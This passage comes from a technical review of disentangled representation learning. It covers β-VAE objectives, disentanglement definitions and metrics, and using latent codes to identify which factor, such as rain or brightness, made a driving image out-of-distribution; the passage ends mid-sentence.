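# Disentangled latent spaces and the identification of factors behind out-of-distribution failures

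## Autoencoders, generative factors and out-of-distribution inputs

A disentangled latent space is a compressed numerical description of data in which separate numbers stand for separate properties. For a street photograph, one number might represent the rain, another the brightness and another the location. Neural networks can learn such descriptions from examples, at least roughly. In their survey *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) give explainability, better generalisation and controllable image generation as the main reasons for wanting them. The descriptions might also help diagnose a system's failures on inputs unlike its training data, by showing which property of the input was unusual.

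In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained NVIDIA's DAVE-II steering network on camera images from two scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. The network steered accurately on a straight road when rain and brightness were within the range of the training scenes. They then tested it in heavier rain than the training scenes covered, at 60% on the simulator's precipitation scale. The steering values drifted and the car crashed into a side wall.

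The right response for the car depends on the cause of the failure. If its software had known that rain was spoiling the camera-based steering, it could have handed control to another controller that uses radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser light). An alarm that only signals an unusual input provides much less information for choosing a response. In another of their tests, rain played no part. The brightness jumped from 20% to 50% after ten seconds, and the steering went wrong from that moment. That failure may well call for a different response even though the symptom is the same.

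### Encoder, decoder and latent space

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns an input x, such as the thousands of pixel values in an image, into a short list of numbers z, called the code. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between x and x̂. Each number in the code is a latent dimension, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space.

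An autoencoder is useful because its middle layer is narrow. If every training example is a point (α, α) on the diagonal of a plane, the single number α describes each example completely, so a one-dimensional code loses nothing. Real images are less simple, but the same principle applies. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, compressed 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits into two numbers. The codes for the digits 4 and 5 fell in separate regions, with the 7s between them, even though the network was not told which digit each image showed. However, nothing in the training required either number to represent a particular property of the digits.

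A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, replaces the single code with a probability distribution. For each input and each latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The network then draws a code from the corresponding normal distribution by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Putting the randomness in ε lets the training signal pass back through μ and σ to the encoder. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the data:

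E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution the encoder outputs for input x, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution that is normally a standard normal in every dimension. The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability, on average over codes drawn from q. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. A β-VAE, the variant behind much of the work on disentanglement, multiplies this penalty by a number β.

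For one latent dimension the KL term has a simple closed form, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive step by step. The divergence is the average, over z drawn from q, of log q(z) − log p(z). For a normal q and a standard normal p that difference is

−ln σ − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2

The average of (z − μ)² is σ², so the middle term contributes −½. The average of z² is μ² + σ². Adding up gives

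KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, then KL = ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 2.32. The displaced mean contributes 2 of this and the narrower spread contributes the remaining 0.32. The KL is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because q and the prior are then the same. A dimension with zero KL for every image has the same distribution for all of them, so it carries no information about the image. A useful dimension therefore has some KL even on ordinary inputs, and a non-zero value alone is not evidence that an input is strange.

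### Factors, perception models and monitors

A generative factor is a variable property of the scene that affects the input. Wang and colleagues use Shape3D as an example, a set of artificial images with six factors: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle. In road scenes, the factors include weather, brightness, road conditions and traffic density. Some factors are continuous, like rain intensity, and others are discrete, like the road segment. In a disentangled latent space, a change in one factor affects only the latent dimension or dimensions that represent it.

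An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the training set, so 60% rain is OOD for a network trained on drier scenes but not for one trained on storms. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate covariate shifts, which leave the correct answer unchanged, from semantic shifts, which introduce classes absent from the training data. Heavier rain on the same straight road is a covariate shift, because the correct steering value is the same and a better network would have found it. They also distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection. The two fields share most of their methods, but an anomaly may be a rare sample from the training distribution itself.

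The driving example involves two models. The perception model is the one whose failure needs explaining. Here it is the steering network, but elsewhere it may be a classifier or a network that locates pedestrians. The monitor is a separate model that runs on the same inputs and flags those that are OOD. Ramakrishna and colleagues built their monitor from a β-VAE and ran it alongside the steering network. Researchers call both kinds of model "detectors", which can be confusing because an object detector and an OOD detector do different jobs. A perception model may correctly handle an input that the monitor flags, or fail on one that the monitor passes.

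Most monitors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm above some threshold. To compare scores without fixing the threshold, researchers plot the share of OOD inputs the monitor catches against the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher for in-distribution inputs than for OOD inputs.

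### Why likelihood is a poor signal

A VAE is trained to maximize a lower bound on log p(x), the log-likelihood of the input under the model. This suggests that one could detect out-of-distribution inputs by training a VAE on ordinary images and flagging any image with a low likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a problem with this idea. They trained several kinds of generative model, including VAEs, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10. For Glow, a normalizing flow (a type of model that computes likelihoods exactly), the CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where lower means more likely. Glow trained on SVHN did not assign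 higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, reported an AUROC below 0.10 for a flow on this pair, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Part of the explanation is that likelihood rewards simplicity. Kim and Yoon start from an identity. Let P be the training distribution, Q the OOD one, M the model and H the entropy, roughly how varied and complex the images are. Then the average log-likelihood on P minus the average on Q equals

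KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

If the model fits its training data perfectly, the second term is zero. But when Q is much simpler than P, H(Q) − H(P) is very negative and can outweigh the first term, so the ordering flips even for a perfect model. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose to nearly 1 when the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. Noise of that size hardly changes what a picture shows, so the score mostly reflected complexity.

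The review *Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related effect, typicality. The most probable point of a distribution may look nothing like a typical sample. In a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, the density peaks at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie about 10 units away, where the log-density is about 50 lower. An OOD input near the peak therefore gets an excellent score.

Li and colleagues argue that better models will not fix this, because the score is the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x) supplies only the denominator. In their example, ordinary data comes from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model, centred on 0, assigns the same density to points at −2 and +2, although the OOD data lies almost entirely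 on the right. A model centred far to the left ranks points from left to right, which is the best possible ranking for this problem. Working the example through gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for the correct model and 0.92 for the one centred far to the left. But choosing that model requires knowing where the OOD data lies, which p(x) does not reveal.

### Why reconstruction error is a poor signal

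The other obvious score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images often reconstructs unusual ones poorly. This isn't guaranteed, because the training objective only measures error on the training data and doesn't limit what else the network can reconstruct.

In the diagonal example, an autoencoder that has learned to copy points (α, α) for α between 0 and 1 may copy (1000, 1000) just as well. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders always have such points, with zero error and arbitrarily far from all the data, and they found similar behaviour in non-linear ones. In the network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, they picked a code far from those of the training digits and decoded it into an image that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47. They searched for this image deliberately,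 so it is weak evidence of how often such cases occur in practice. Whether the failure appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and it sometimes disappeared in one pass over the training data and returned in the next. Without examples of future anomalies, a user cannot reliably tell which runs have the failure.

Restricting the network helps, but too much restriction causes other errors. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe two opposite failures. A network with too much freedom can reproduce blends of the normal groups that belong to none of them, so it misses anomalies. A network with too little freedom keeps what the groups share but loses what is specific to each, so it flags normal data as anomalous.

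Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, measured this trade-off in β-VAEs trained on brain scans of healthy people. Raising β from 1 to 50 increased the reconstruction error on healthy scans from 0.00114 to 0.00126, but it also raised the average precision with which the error map identified simulated signs of Alzheimer's disease from 48% to 56%. The model with the best reconstructions was the worst detector. On scans of real patients, where the test was only to tell patients from healthy people, no model was significantly better than another, so the evidence for the trade-off comes from the simulated cases.

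### From the score to the code

These failures drew attention to the latent space, where an image's code may be far from those of the training images even when its reconstruction error is small. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) added this distance to the reconstruction error. They trained each autoencoder on a single digit and treated the other nine as OOD. For the digit 8, with an eight-dimensional code, adding the distance raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.836. For the digit 5, it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802 with a two-dimensional code but raised it from 0.807 to 0.944 with 32 dimensions.

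Senellart and colleagues found similar evidence in brain scans. The codes of healthy and simulated diseased scans lay at least ten times as far apart as those of two healthy groups. This separation was a problem for their method, which needs the decoder to return a healthy-looking brain, but a monitor that reads the codes directly can use it to detect anomalies. Bouman and Heskes warn that anomalies can also land among the codes of normal data, so the latent space does not guarantee detection either.

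The code also has many coordinates, whereas likelihood and total reconstruction error are each a single number per image. If one coordinate follows rain and another follows brightness, the one that has moved might show which factor changed. A map of the reconstruction error over the pixels can show where an image is odd, which suits a brain lesion, but it is less useful for rain and brightness because they affect the whole image.

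For the car in the simulator, that still leaves three separate questions:

- Is the image OOD?
- Which factor makes it OOD?
- Did that factor cause the steering network to fail?

Ramakrishna and colleagues use their monitor to answer the first two questions. Answering the second is OOD reasoning, for which they wanted a disentangled code. The third is about the steering network, and their β-VAE encodes the camera image without access to what that network computes from it. Rain could be far above its training level while an unfamiliar stretch of road causes the steering error. A monitor that named rain would then correctly identify an unusual feature of the image but not the cause of the crash, and switching to radar might not prevent it.

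## What it means for a latent space to be disentangled, and how it is measured

Disentanglement roughly means that each factor has its own part of the code. Researchers agree on this but not on the details, some of which determine whether a code is useful for OOD reasoning.

### One dimension, one factor

The usual starting point is an informal definition from Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013). As Wang and colleagues word it, a disentangled representation separates the distinct, independent and informative factors in the data. A single latent dimension is sensitive to changes in one factor and "relatively invariant" to changes in the others.

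This limits what each dimension may respond to, but it doesn't rule out two dimensions both responding to rain. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the common intuition in the other direction, which is not equivalent: a change in one factor should change one number in the code.

Eastwood and Williams pulled the requirements apart in 2018. Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, summarises their three criteria:

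- **Disentanglement:** each latent dimension captures at most one factor.
- **Completeness:** a single latent dimension captures each factor.
- **Informativeness:** the code contains the information needed to predict the factors.

Confusingly, "disentanglement" is both the name of one criterion and the field's word for all of them together.

For a monitor, completeness matters less than the other criteria. If rain occupies two dimensions, the monitor can track both, so a lack of completeness is mostly an inconvenience. But if one dimension captures both rain and brightness, you cannot tell from an unusual value which of them is unusual. And if the code contains no information about rain, the monitor cannot detect heavy rain.

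### Consistency and restrictiveness

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) turned the intuition into two equations. Let s be the factor of interest, say rain, and r all the other factors. Let g be the true process that turns factor values into an image. One part of the encoder, e₁, outputs the dimension meant for rain, and the other, e₂, outputs the remaining dimensions.

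For consistency, draw one value of s, then draw the other factors twice, as r and r′, from the values that occur with that s. The rain dimension must come out the same both times:

E‖e₁(g(s, r)) − e₁(g(s, r′))‖² = 0

For restrictiveness, draw r once and the rain twice, as s and s′. Now the remaining dimensions must not change:

E‖e₂(g(s, r)) − e₂(g(s′, r))‖² = 0

The rain dimension disentangles rain when both equations hold, and neither equation implies the other. In the code (rain, rain + brightness), the first dimension is consistent because it depends only on rain, but it isn't restricted because changing the rain also changes the second dimension. In the code (rain + brightness, brightness), the first dimension is restricted because changing the rain changes no other dimension, but it isn't consistent because changing the brightness changes it too.

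Without consistency, a monitor can report unusual rain just because the afternoon is bright. Without restrictiveness, a real storm also pushes the brightness dimension to an extreme value, so the monitor identifies both factors as causes.

Consistency for one group of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for all the others, and consistency for every factor amounts to full disentanglement. Shu and colleagues use rules like these to work out what a given kind of supervision guarantees. The equations also apply when factors are correlated, because the second draw comes from the values that occur alongside the first.

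These conditions do not guarantee two properties that would be useful in a monitor. The code need not increase with the rain, so an extreme value of the factor need not produce an extreme value of the code. And a dimension that never changes satisfies the consistency equation trivially. Shu and colleagues exclude that case by also requiring that the image determine every factor and that the model's generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. Each factor is then an invertible function of its part of the code.

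### Symmetries and interventions

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) bases its definition on transformations of the world instead of a list of factors. Its example is a small grid on which one object can move horizontally or vertically, or change colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side reappears on the other. These transformations can be combined and undone, so they form a mathematical group, G. This group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, written G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c.

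Let f map a state of the world w to its code, by way of the image. The representation is disentangled with respect to that split if two conditions hold:

- The transformations also act on codes, and f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every transformation g. Moving the object and then encoding the picture gives the same result as encoding first and then transforming the code.
- The code space splits into three subspaces, and each changes only under its own subgroup.

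A stricter version, which *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) builds on, also requires each transformation to act on its subspace linearly, as multiplication by a matrix.

The definition does not fix the number of dimensions in a subspace or the direction of its axes, so it does not require completeness. However, the result depends on how the group is split. The same group may also split into subgroups that mix colour with position, and Higgins and colleagues leave the search for the natural split to future work. The definition also relies on the wrap-around edges, because without them a step to the right from the last column would lead nowhere. Rain intensity stops at zero instead of wrapping around, so the definition suits it less well than hue.

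Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define disentanglement in terms of cause and effect. In their model, the factors cause the image but not one another, though hidden common causes may make the factors correlated. In their example, 3D printers can make certain shapes only in certain colours, so shape and colour are correlated in the data, even though repainting an object wouldn't change its shape.

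This is why they distinguish observing a colour from setting it. Among the red objects in the data, the average shape code may be unusual simply because most red objects are cubes. That says nothing against the code. The proper test holds the shape fixed, sets the colour to various values, and checks whether the shape code moves. Their Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) reports the worst case:

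IRS = 1 − (largest shift with the factor of interest held fixed) / (largest shift with nothing held fixed)

The upper shift is an average over the values of the factor of interest. A score of 1 means that no setting of the other factors moves the code.

Some factors cause others. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pendulum and a lamp, which determine the position and length of a shadow. If the shadow counts as a factor, moving the lamp changes more than one factor, and the informal definition no longer specifies how the code should change.

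### Independence, sparsity and information

Wang and colleagues read the informal definition as implying that the latent dimensions are statistically independent, and many training methods aim for exactly that. But independence and disentanglement are different properties. Take two independent factors, a and b, each with a standard normal distribution, and the code

z₁ = (a + b)/√2, z₂ = (a − b)/√2

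The two dimensions are again independent standard normals, yet each responds equally to both factors. Locatello and colleagues prove that such mixtures exist for any set of independent factors with a density, so one cannot tell from unlabelled data alone which code is disentangled. Conversely, if rain and darkness tend to occur together, the dimensions of a perfectly disentangled code are correlated too, and forcing them to be independent would damage the code.

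Sparsity is also distinct from disentanglement. A code is sparse if most of its entries are zero for any given input. Suppose that rain and brightness each have three levels, and that a code has nine entries, one for each combination, with only the matching entry switched on. A code of zeros and ones could distinguish the nine cases with fewer active entries per image on average only by marking one case with all zeros. But no entry in the nine-entry code represents rain or brightness alone, and changing either factor switches one entry off and another on. The two-entry code (rain, brightness) is disentangled but usually contains no zeros.

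A code can contain all the information about the factors without being disentangled. The mixture of a and b above loses nothing, since adding the two dimensions and dividing by √2 gives back a, and a model trained with labels could read either factor from it. Disentanglement also requires the information about each factor to sit in a known place. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, a β-VAE had the best disentanglement and completeness, at 0.305 and 0.365, but an ordinary VAE came close to it in informativeness. The β-VAE's stronger penalty seems mainly to have rearranged information that the ordinary VAE also captured.

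### Hard cases

Whether a code counts as disentangled can depend on how the factors are listed. For example, a code with separate red, green and blue values spreads one factor over three dimensions if hue is on the list, while a single hue dimension mixes three factors if red, green and blue are listed instead. Higgins and colleagues accept either code as a basis for a colour subspace, provided that only colour affects that subspace.

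In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes resistance, and resistance and current together fix voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A two-dimensional code may therefore be complete if only the independent quantities count as factors, but miss half the factors if all four count. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation.

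Rotation is harder to represent, because no single continuous axis can give every angle its own code. Suppose an encoder maps each angle θ continuously to a number f(θ). The difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) changes sign after half a turn, so it must be zero at some angle, where two opposite orientations share the same code. The encoder can avoid this collision only if its output jumps somewhere, for instance by giving 359° and 1° codes at opposite ends of the axis. A monitor would then register a large change after a turn of only 2°.

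Two dimensions solve the problem because cos θ and sin θ together identify every angle and vary continuously with it. Suter and colleagues allow for this by defining their score on groups of dimensions. A variant of the β-VAE trained on the grid world of Higgins and colleagues instead used one axis per factor, learning three coordinates for the two positions and the colour. Each coordinate responded to its own factor roughly as the definition requires, but the coordinates did not preserve the circular structure.

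Turning an object in three dimensions by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations therefore does not split into one subgroup per axis, so a code cannot disentangle rotations about the three axes under Higgins and colleagues' definition. One subspace has to represent all three, although it can still be separate from the subspace for colour.

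A different problem arises when two factors always occur together. Suppose the rain determines the brightness exactly in every training image. Drawing the rain once and "everything else" twice then produces the same brightness both times. If these are the only two factors, every possible code passes the consistency test, including one whose rain dimension responds only to brightness. The causal definition gives the right answer in principle, because it depends on what would happen if someone darkened a dry scene. But estimating that from data requires images of dark, dry scenes, which the training set lacks. The first such image the car meets is OOD, and no earlier image could show whether the dimension responds to rain or brightness.

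Under the definitions, spreading a factor over several dimensions is a lesser fault because it violates only completeness. In practice, the danger is that an engineer will label only some of those dimensions. If one dimension tracks drizzle and another tracks heavy rain, and the engineer labels only the drizzle dimension as "rain", the monitor will miss heavy rain.

A single list of factors is hard to apply to scenes with several objects, since "object size" has no single value when there are two pedestrians. Dang-Nhu therefore evaluates models that divide the code into slots, one per object. The evaluation measures separately whether each object has its own slot and whether the properties within a slot are disentangled. The result must not depend on the order of the slots, because swapping two of them leaves the image unchanged.

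### The mutual information gap

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG) in 2018. It builds on entropy, H(s), which measures in bits how uncertain a factor s is before anyone looks at the code. The mutual information I(z; s) = H(s) − H(s | z) is the part of that uncertainty which knowing the latent dimension z removes. For K factors,

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; sₖ) − I(z_next; sₖ)] / H(sₖ)

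Here z_best is the latent dimension with the most information about factor sₖ, and z_next is the dimension with the second most. The score is 1 if every factor has one dimension that determines it completely and no other dimension has any information about it.

Suppose rain and brightness are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. For six codes, the table lists the information each dimension carries about these factors and the resulting MIG. The last column applies Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement formula to the same numbers. This formula converts each dimension's information about the factors into shares that add up to 1, computes 1 − H(shares)/log K for each dimension, and averages the results, weighting each dimension by its part of the total information.

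| Code | Bits about rain, by dimension | Bits about brightness, by dimension | MIG | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (rain, brightness) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (rain, rain + brightness) | 1, ½ | 0, ½ | ½ | ½ |
| (rain + brightness, rain − brightness) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 | 0 |
| (rain, rain, brightness, brightness) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2 × rain + brightness, noise) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
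| (rain, noise) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | ½ | 1 |

The halves come from the sum and the difference. The sum of rain and brightness can be 0, 1 or 2. In half of the images it is 0 or 2, which determines the value of rain exactly. In the other half it is 1, and both values of rain are equally likely. Knowing the sum therefore removes half a bit of uncertainty about rain, and the same holds for the difference.

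The third code fully encodes both factors, since half the sum of its two dimensions is the rain and half their difference is the brightness. Its MIG is still zero because the two dimensions are equally informative about each factor. The fourth code also has a MIG of zero because it stores each factor twice, even though none of its dimensions mixes the factors.

The fifth code is the worrying one for OOD reasoning. Its first dimension takes the values 0 to 3, one for each combination of rain and brightness, so it determines both factors, and MIG is a perfect 1. A value of 5 would be outside the training range, but it could come from more rain, more brightness, or both. As Locatello and colleagues point out, MIG measures completeness: it falls when several dimensions share a factor, but not when several factors share a dimension. A monitor can tolerate the first case but not the second.

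With continuous factors and real encoders, the calculation must be approximated. Locatello and colleagues sort the values of each dimension into 20 bins and estimate the information from 10,000 images. They use the mean μ that the encoder outputs, whereas Chen and colleagues use codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, so two published MIG values may not measure quite the same thing.

### The other scores

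Several other scores are in common use. Locatello and colleagues compute them as follows:

- **The β-VAE score** comes from pairs of images that share the value of one factor and differ in the rest. A linear classifier has to name the shared factor from the average absolute difference between the codes, and its accuracy is the score.
- **The FactorVAE score** uses batches of images that share the value of one factor. The latent dimension that varies least, relative to its usual spread, casts a vote for that factor, and the score is the accuracy of a majority-vote classifier built from many such votes.
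- **The SAP score** (separated attribute predictability) comes from predicting each factor from one latent dimension at a time. It is the gap in performance between the two best dimensions, averaged over factors.
- **The DCI scores** are Eastwood and Williams's three criteria in numerical form. A model such as a set of boosted decision trees predicts each factor from the whole code, and the importance it assigns to each dimension takes the place of the bits in the table above. The same calculation by factor instead of by dimension gives completeness, and the prediction error gives informativeness.

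SAP and MIG measure completeness, while the β-VAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement scores measure whether dimensions mix factors. *L-VAE* (2025) groups four of these scores the same way, listing SAP and MIG under compactness and the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores under modularity. These scores are still used. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, reports DCI, FactorVAE and MIG scores.

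### Where the scores disagree

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models, using six methods on eight image datasets, and computed the scores for each model. On dSprites and two of its variants, most of the scores ranked the models similarly. On the other datasets, the scores agreed mildly, and IRS agreed poorly with the rest.

Two of their models, trained on the Shape3D images, show how much MIG and DCI disentanglement scores can differ. The models seemed about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one latent dimension at a time and looked at the decoded images. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but their DCI disentanglement scores were 0.77 and 0.94. The second is probably the better choice for a monitor, although it would look half as good if a paper reported only MIG.

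The disagreement also affects how people tune models. Locatello and colleagues picked the training settings that did best on one score, then compared them with randomly chosen settings under a new random seed. On the same score and the same images, the picked settings did at least as well 81.9% of the time. When the comparison used a different score, drawn at random, that fell to 62.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

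Disentanglement scores disagree partly because they estimate the link between factors and dimensions differently. For one model, object colour and object size appeared the most entangled using tree-based importances, while viewing angle and wall colour did using mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally computed from both kinds of estimate.

Averages can also hide weaknesses. Suter and colleagues examined a latent dimension that followed the size of a shape almost linearly. It ranked in the top 18% of dimensions by feature importance and the top 33% by mutual information. But changing the shape's position or orientation could still shift it considerably, and it ranked in the bottom 4% by IRS. Position and orientation each had a weak or noisy influence on their own, so scores based on pairs of one factor and one dimension missed their combined effect.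 The worst case matters more than the average for a monitor that raises an alarm at extreme values.

The metrics still disagree in newer studies. *From Core to Detail* (2026) compares a new kind of normalizing flow with several VAEs on dSprites. The flow matched the best VAE on MIG, but scored lower on DCI and slightly higher on the FactorVAE score (0.81 against 0.78). One reason for the disagreement is that the FactorVAE score does not drop when a factor occupies two dimensions.

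Joshi and colleagues took the encoder out of the question. They made up the factor values themselves and computed the codes by formula, so they knew in advance what the right score was. Any error then had to come from the metric. They found serious errors in every metric they examined closely:

- **Correlated factors.** With five or more factors and a perfect encoder, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between the factors rose to 0.99. When rain and brightness nearly always go together, the brightness dimension is also informative about rain, and the gap closes.
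- **Missing factors.** DCI disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 for a code that keeps some factors cleanly and drops the others entirely. A factor that no dimension predicts gets no weight in the average. The last row of the table above is a small instance.
- **Extra dimensions.** For codes that mix the factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though the factors were no better separated.

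Their codes were exact formulas, and they did not study discrete factors or encoders with random outputs, so these errors may differ in size in a trained VAE. But the effect of correlation follows directly from the MIG formula, so it should also appear there. On real roads, rain and poor light often coincide, so a low MIG may be due more to this correlation than to the encoder.

### Labels and the training distribution

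All of these scores require known factor values. Computing MIG for rain, for example, requires knowing how hard it was raining in each image. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also require new images with a chosen factor held fixed. A simulator supplies both the factor values and the new images, but people would have to label ordinary camera footage. Small samples also give unstable results. Locatello and colleagues got repeatable rankings with 10,000 labelled examples and much less stable ones with 100. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, MIG could not be computed from 50 samples, and both MIG and DCI needed roughly 500 for trustworthy estimates.

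Consistency and restrictiveness are a partial exception. Shu and colleagues note that one can test an encoder for both using pairs of images known to share a factor, even if the factor's value is unknown. Two photographs taken seconds apart in the same rain might work. Pairing images is easier than measuring the rain, but someone still has to supply the information that they share a factor. Without any information about the factors, researchers can only inspect decoded images by eye.

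Even with perfect labels, a score describes the encoder only on the images used to compute it, which normally come from the training distribution. For example, an encoder trained on rain between 0 and 30% could have a first dimension that equals the rain up to 30% and the rain plus the brightness above that. Every score on the training range would be perfect, but the code would be entangled above 30%, where the monitor depends on it being disentangled. Kim and Mnih, who invented FactorVAE, called their own notion of disentanglement "clearly a simplistic one", in a passage that Dang-Nhu quotes, and thought it better suited to synthetic data with independent factors than to most realistic data.

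Tonnaer tested a mild version of the problem, using factor values that appeared in training but in combinations that did not. Both ordinary disentanglement models and ones built on the symmetry-based definition performed poorly in the harder settings. The symmetry-based model's encoder still transformed its codes in roughly the right way, even where its decoder could not reproduce the image. This is encouraging for a monitor that uses only the code. However, the tests kept each factor within its training range, so they do not cover a case like 60% rain, which is outside that range.

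## How training objectives encourage disentanglement

Every score in the previous section requires known factor values, so none can serve as a training objective on unlabelled images. Researchers instead encourage disentanglement indirectly, by limiting the information in the code, penalising dependence between its dimensions or restricting the values it can take. They assume that encoding each factor separately is the easiest way to satisfy these constraints.

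### The price of information in a β-VAE

The β-VAE's objective, with β usually above 1, is

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent dimension as a noisy channel, where the mean μ is the signal and σ is the size of the noise. To carry information, a dimension needs different means for different images or a smaller σ, and both increase the KL. Averaged over the data, the KL is an upper bound on the information a dimension carries, so β in effect sets how heavily training penalizes that information.

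A linear example shows the effect of raising β. Suppose a linear encoder and decoder are trained on images that vary along three perpendicular directions in pixel space, with normal distributions of variance 16, 4 and 1. The decoder also assumes pixel noise of variance s². Dividing the objective by β shows that raising β has the same effect as raising the noise variance to v = βs². Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, uses this equivalence to explain why a high β blurs reconstructions.

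In the best solution, a direction with variance λ above v gets its own latent dimension, with σ² = v/λ, an average KL of ½ ln(λ/v) and a squared reconstruction error of v. A direction with λ below v gets no dimension, and its whole variance becomes reconstruction error. For s² = 0.5 the numbers are as follows, with the KL in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Variance of the direction | KL, β = 1 | Error, β = 1 | KL, β = 4 | Error, β = 4 |
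|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3.12 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 5 |

Going from β = 1 to β = 4 more than halves the information in the code and more than triples the reconstruction error. The code loses the weakest direction because the dimension that represented it collapses to the prior, with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image. Any other setting would increase the KL penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error. Spare dimensions collapse even at β = 1, because using them would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

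The objective favors factors that explain more of the variance in the pixels, and these are not necessarily the most dangerous ones. If light rain changes few pixels, a high β may remove it from the code even though the steering network is sensitive to it, and the monitor then has no dimension for detecting it. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, point out that if β is too high, the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors. Disentanglement therefore peaks at some intermediate β, where the reconstructions are already worse than an ordinary VAE's.

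Within that range, a higher β can make the code much more orderly. Burgess and colleagues trained two models on pictures of a blurred spot on a black canvas, which varied only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four dimensions, and small changes in the code sometimes made the spot jump. With β = 150, the model used two dimensions and the spot moved smoothly. They argue that a high β makes the latent distributions of different images overlap, so the decoder often confuses neighbouring codes. This causes the least error when neighbouring codes represent similar images.

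### Releasing capacity gradually

If information is scarce, the model should encode the most valuable factor first. Burgess and colleagues tested this on dSprites with a simplified model that received the true factors and learned how much noise to add to each. They raised the total information from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only the shape's position. It added size at about 6 nats, then shape and orientation, and its reconstructions were good by 23.8 nats.

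They then built this order into the training of a real VAE by replacing the β-weighted penalty with

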